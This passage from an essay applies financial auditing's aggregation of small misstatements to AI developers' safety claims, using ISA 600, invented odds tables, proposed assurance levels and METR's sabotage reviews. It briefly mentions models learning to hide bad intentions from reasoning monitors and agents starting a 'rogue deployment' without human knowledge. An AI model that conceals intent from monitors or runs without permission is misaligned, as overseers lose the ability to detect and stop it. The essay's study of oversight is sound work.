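A small bias in every part also uses up much of the allowance. If each part overstates its figure by 5 on average, the biases add up to 50 across the ten parts, and the limit for random errors falls from 32 to 16.

Under the IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised)*, the international standard for group audits, the limit for each part must be lower than the limit for the group. The parts' limits may still add up to more than the group's, as ten limits of 32 do, but how much more is a matter of judgement. Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008) works through an example of a group with five equal parts and a limit of $5 million. Giving each part $1 million would lead to a lot of unnecessary checking. Giving each part the full $5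 million, with a 5% risk of missing a material error in each, would leave a 23% risk of missing at least one. The article suggests limits of up to $2.5 million each, close to the $2.2 million that the square-root rule gives. Whatever the limits, the errors that auditors find and project must total less than $5 million.

Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, complained that the standards didn't specify how to set these limits, and that the methods in use varied widely and lacked theoretical support.

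ISA 600 has two other rules that would suit a chain of claims. First, the auditor of each part has to report every misstatement that is more than trivial for the whole group, even if it is well within that part's own limit. They also have to report any sign that managers are biased. Second, the group auditor alone is responsible for the result and normally may not mention the other auditors in the final report, so a long list of contributors can't be used to share the blame.

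### Keeping a list for safety claims

An AI developer could use the same method, treating each link in the chain as one of the parts. It would first work out how large an error would change the decision. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards if a model has a 20% chance of being able to break into well-defended networks, and its board reads that the chance is 12%. These probabilities correspond to odds of 0.25 and 0.136, so a decision not to add the safeguards would be wrong if misstatements had together lowered the odds by a factor of more than 1.83. If the board had read 19%, a factor of 1.07 would have been enough, and almost any misstatement could have been material.

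An auditor then traces the claim back to the test records and lists each misstatement with its direction. The figures here are invented.

| Misstatement | Kind | The model looks | Correcting it multiplies the odds by | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed runs counted as failures | Factual | Too safe | 1.25 | Test engineer |
| Near misses left out | Factual | Too safe | 1.15 | System card's writer |
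| Basic tools treated as the best available | Judgemental | Too safe | 1.20 | Safety team |
| Scoring errors in a sample of transcripts | Projected | Too safe | 1.15 | Scorer |
| Test networks treated as realistic, although real ones are harder to break into | Judgemental | Too dangerous | 0.90 | Safety team |

If the developer corrected only one of these, the estimate would stay below 15%. Correcting all five multiplies the odds by 1.79 and raises the estimate to 19.6%, just under the cut-off. An auditor following ISA 450 would consider looking further before reporting that nothing is material, because correcting one more misstatement that had lowered the odds by under 3% would reverse the decision.

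The result also depends on the last row, the only one that makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Without it, the estimate would be 21.3%. The SEC's staff advised particular care when offsetting an estimated error against one that can be measured precisely. An engineer can count crashed runs, but the difficulty of real networks is partly a matter of opinion, so the auditor should probably not rely on the last row to keep the total below the limit.

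The developer can also set a limit for each link in advance. In the earlier six-link example, the true probability was 30% and the cut-off 20%, so the odds could fall by a factor of 1.71 before the decision changed. Each writer can therefore lower the odds by at most about 9% if all six err in the same direction, or about 20% if their errors are independent. The writers in that example each lowered the odds by 15%, which is within the 20% limit but over the 9% limit. A developer whose staff all want the release to go ahead should use the stricter limit.

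Some misstatements deserve attention whatever their size. The SEC staff's factors have fairly natural counterparts in AI safety:

| A small accounting error may be material if it | A small safety misstatement may be material if it |
|---|---|
| turns a loss into a profit | moves a model from above a capability threshold to below it |
| hides a change in a trend | hides that a model is much closer to the threshold than its predecessor |
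| hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | hides a failure to keep a public safety commitment |
| affects compliance with regulations | makes a legally required test look complete |
| increases managers' pay | allows a release on which bonuses depend |

The person who made a misstatement is usually best placed to correct it, but the person responsible for the top claim should keep the list and judge the total. Reviewers of single sections should report even misstatements that seem unimportant, since they can't know whether several other sections contain similar ones. The board should receive any uncorrected misstatements, with the reasons they were not corrected. The SEC staff's point about cost also applies here. Changing "0 of 16" to an accurate count of Anthropic's survey answers would have taken minutes, so the error's small size would be a poor reason to leave it in.

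### What does not carry over

The multipliers in the example are the weakest part of the method because somebody has to guess them. Accountants can add an overvalued warehouse to an unpaid bill because both are in pounds, but a dropped "probably" and a test that ran only in English have no common unit.

Accountants have a milder form of this problem. A misleading description in the notes to the accounts has no amount, so auditors can't add such errors together, as ISA 450 acknowledges. They still have to judge them together, for example by asking whether several concern the same subject and would change a reader's understanding of it. An auditor of safety claims could do this without a common unit by rewriting the board summary with every correction included and asking the board whether it would make the same decision. Board members who hadn't read the first version would be the best judges,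 since the others may be reluctant to change their minds.

Safety auditors also have no independent figure for a model's true level of risk against which to check an estimate. A financial auditor can compare the cash in a company's books with the bank's figure, and a difference shows that something is missing even before anyone knows what. Even a long period without harm can't serve as that check, because it may be luck or may mean only that nobody has tried to misuse the model in a way that would work.

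Accounts cover a fixed period and follow agreed rules, so two accountants will often agree on the right figure. In AI safety, experts disagree about what many tests measure, so most entries on a safety list would be judgemental. Developers can also change a model's tools or filters the day after an assessment, and the list would need updating whenever the system changed.

### Proposed audits of AI developers

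*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system much like financial auditing, in which outside experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. Its many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from such a system.

They want auditors to examine the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, which occur when an auditor judges the whole of something from only a part or a simplified version of it.

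| Form of abstraction error | Example |
|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The auditor examines the main public product, but an internal model with wider permissions is riskier. |
| Configuration drift | The company relaxes a filter after the audit. |
| Safe parts, unsafe assembly | The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but does harm when software lets it carry out many steps. |
| Boundary mismatch | The public service is secure, but a thief could copy the model from the company's servers. |

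A list of misstatements can omit these errors, because every sentence about the audited part may be accurate. The error appears only when somebody applies the finding to the whole company, often in the final summary.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Length | How much of the chain the auditor checks | What the auditor could miss |
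|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks | Runs its own tests on one system and mostly accepts the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads some logs and decision records, and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Can examine any system, decision or record, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
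| AAL-4 | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. The two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January 2026.

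The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for detecting honest drift. An AAL-1 auditor can confirm that a system card agrees with the company's other documents without learning that all of them omit the crashed runs. An AAL-2 auditor who repeats the test would have a good chance of seeing the crashes. The higher levels mainly add protection against deliberate concealment.

A thorough auditor would still have to combine the findings. Brundage and colleagues call for research towards an "organizational safety and security case" that would bring different kinds of evidence into one assessment of a company's risk. Until someone develops one, auditors will have to judge the total largely by experience.

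### METR's sabotage reviews and Frontier Risk Report

Besides reviewing Anthropic's section on automated research, METR has twice reviewed the company's arguments about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but listed nine minor issues and three significant ones. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, many of which Anthropic addressed by revising its report.

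Besides the final document, METR read an unredacted version, an internal critique and samples of test data, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One assumption was about the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. A model may learn to hide such signs if its training penalises them. Anthropic first answered that its training had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. A reviewer who accepted that answer would have endorsed a misstatement. METR asked for details, and Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

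However, METR couldn't check everything. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power behind its models.

None of the twelve remaining issues suggests that Anthropic overstated the risk, and most would weaken its case for safety, so their effects add up rather than cancel out. METR considered the evidence as a whole and found it strong enough for the main conclusion, but it didn't explain how it had weighed the twelve issues together.

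METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Financial auditors likewise treat one error as a possible sign of others.

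METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small-scale "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to stop. METR based this conclusion on its own tests, public sources and confidential information from the companies. Because METR was building a new chain of claims, it didn't have to check every claim in the companies' chains.

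The companies did not have the right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could have quietly left the project before approving the use of its information, and they could redact or anonymise confidential details. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

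METR stands by its conclusions, and each omission may have been reasonable. But all the omissions favoured the companies, so an accountant in METR's position would have kept a list of them and judged their combined effect. One reader commented under METR's summary that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Laws and pledges

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an audit of either the chain or the final document. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Every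 writer in the network-intrusion example could probably have used that defence.

In the EU, companies that sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) must let independent outside evaluators test their highest-risk models, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. These tests add evidence, but the code doesn't require the evaluators to compare the company's final report with its records. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it could trace a whole chain.

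American companies have since made broader promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), they committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are familiar parts of financial auditing, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Much will depend on what each company hires its auditor to do, because an auditor who only has to confirm that a company reviews its system cards might never look at a test log.

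In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could watch tests as they happen and read drafts before anyone removes a caveat. Whether they have to recheck the whole chain depends on their terms. Working beside the staff every day could also make the staff harder to criticise.

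### Ritual, capture and one more summary

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against relying on audits in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. The organisation then produces the records auditors want to see, which may have little to do with how well it does its work. When an audit fails, people tend to demand more audits and seldom ask whether auditing can do what they expect of it.

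Even the rules against aggregated errors can become a formality. According to training slides for auditors by HPL Associates (2026), inspectors of group audits keep finding that auditors set the limits for the parts mechanically and ignore aggregation risk, which is the reason for having the limits. A safety team could just as easily fill in a list of misstatements with guesses that always total slightly less than the limit.

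Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want auditors to choose their own measures, so that companies can't prepare for a fixed set of questions. ISA 600 recommends some unpredictability in what auditors test. Neither practice guarantees a good audit, but both make it harder to satisfy an auditor with paperwork alone. Power's criticism is also weaker where auditors can examine the work directly, as an auditor of AI tests can by rerunning some of them.

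Auditors may also become too close to the companies they check. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Hoping to keep a paying client can lead even an honest auditor to see a doubtful figure as acceptable without noticing the influence.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one the US created after Enron's collapse. The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat gives some reason to expect results, since auditors reported far more honestly when the companies they inspected no longer chose and paid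 them. But independent funding wouldn't solve METR's problem, which is access. An evaluator who needs a company's invitation risks losing access by annoying it. A legal right to see the records would remove that risk.

Finally, somebody will summarise the audit's opinion. In an example AAL-1 finding from Brundage and colleagues, auditors spent three weeks testing a system through its ordinary interface and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In a board paper, this could easily become "auditors found no cyber risk".

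Financial auditors limit the damage by using a few standard forms of opinion, so that a word such as "qualified" is enough to show that the auditor had reservations. An assurance level could do the same, because "AAL-1" is short enough to be repeated intact in several summaries, but it only helps readers who know what it means. Many people believe that a clean opinion on a company's accounts means the company is healthy or free of fraud, and they might take "passed an AAL-1 audit" to mean that a model is safe. Auditors could write a one-sentence summary of the audit themselves and let companies cite the audit only in those words. They could also ask to see the board paper before it goes out, and add any sentence stronger than their own to the list of misstatements.
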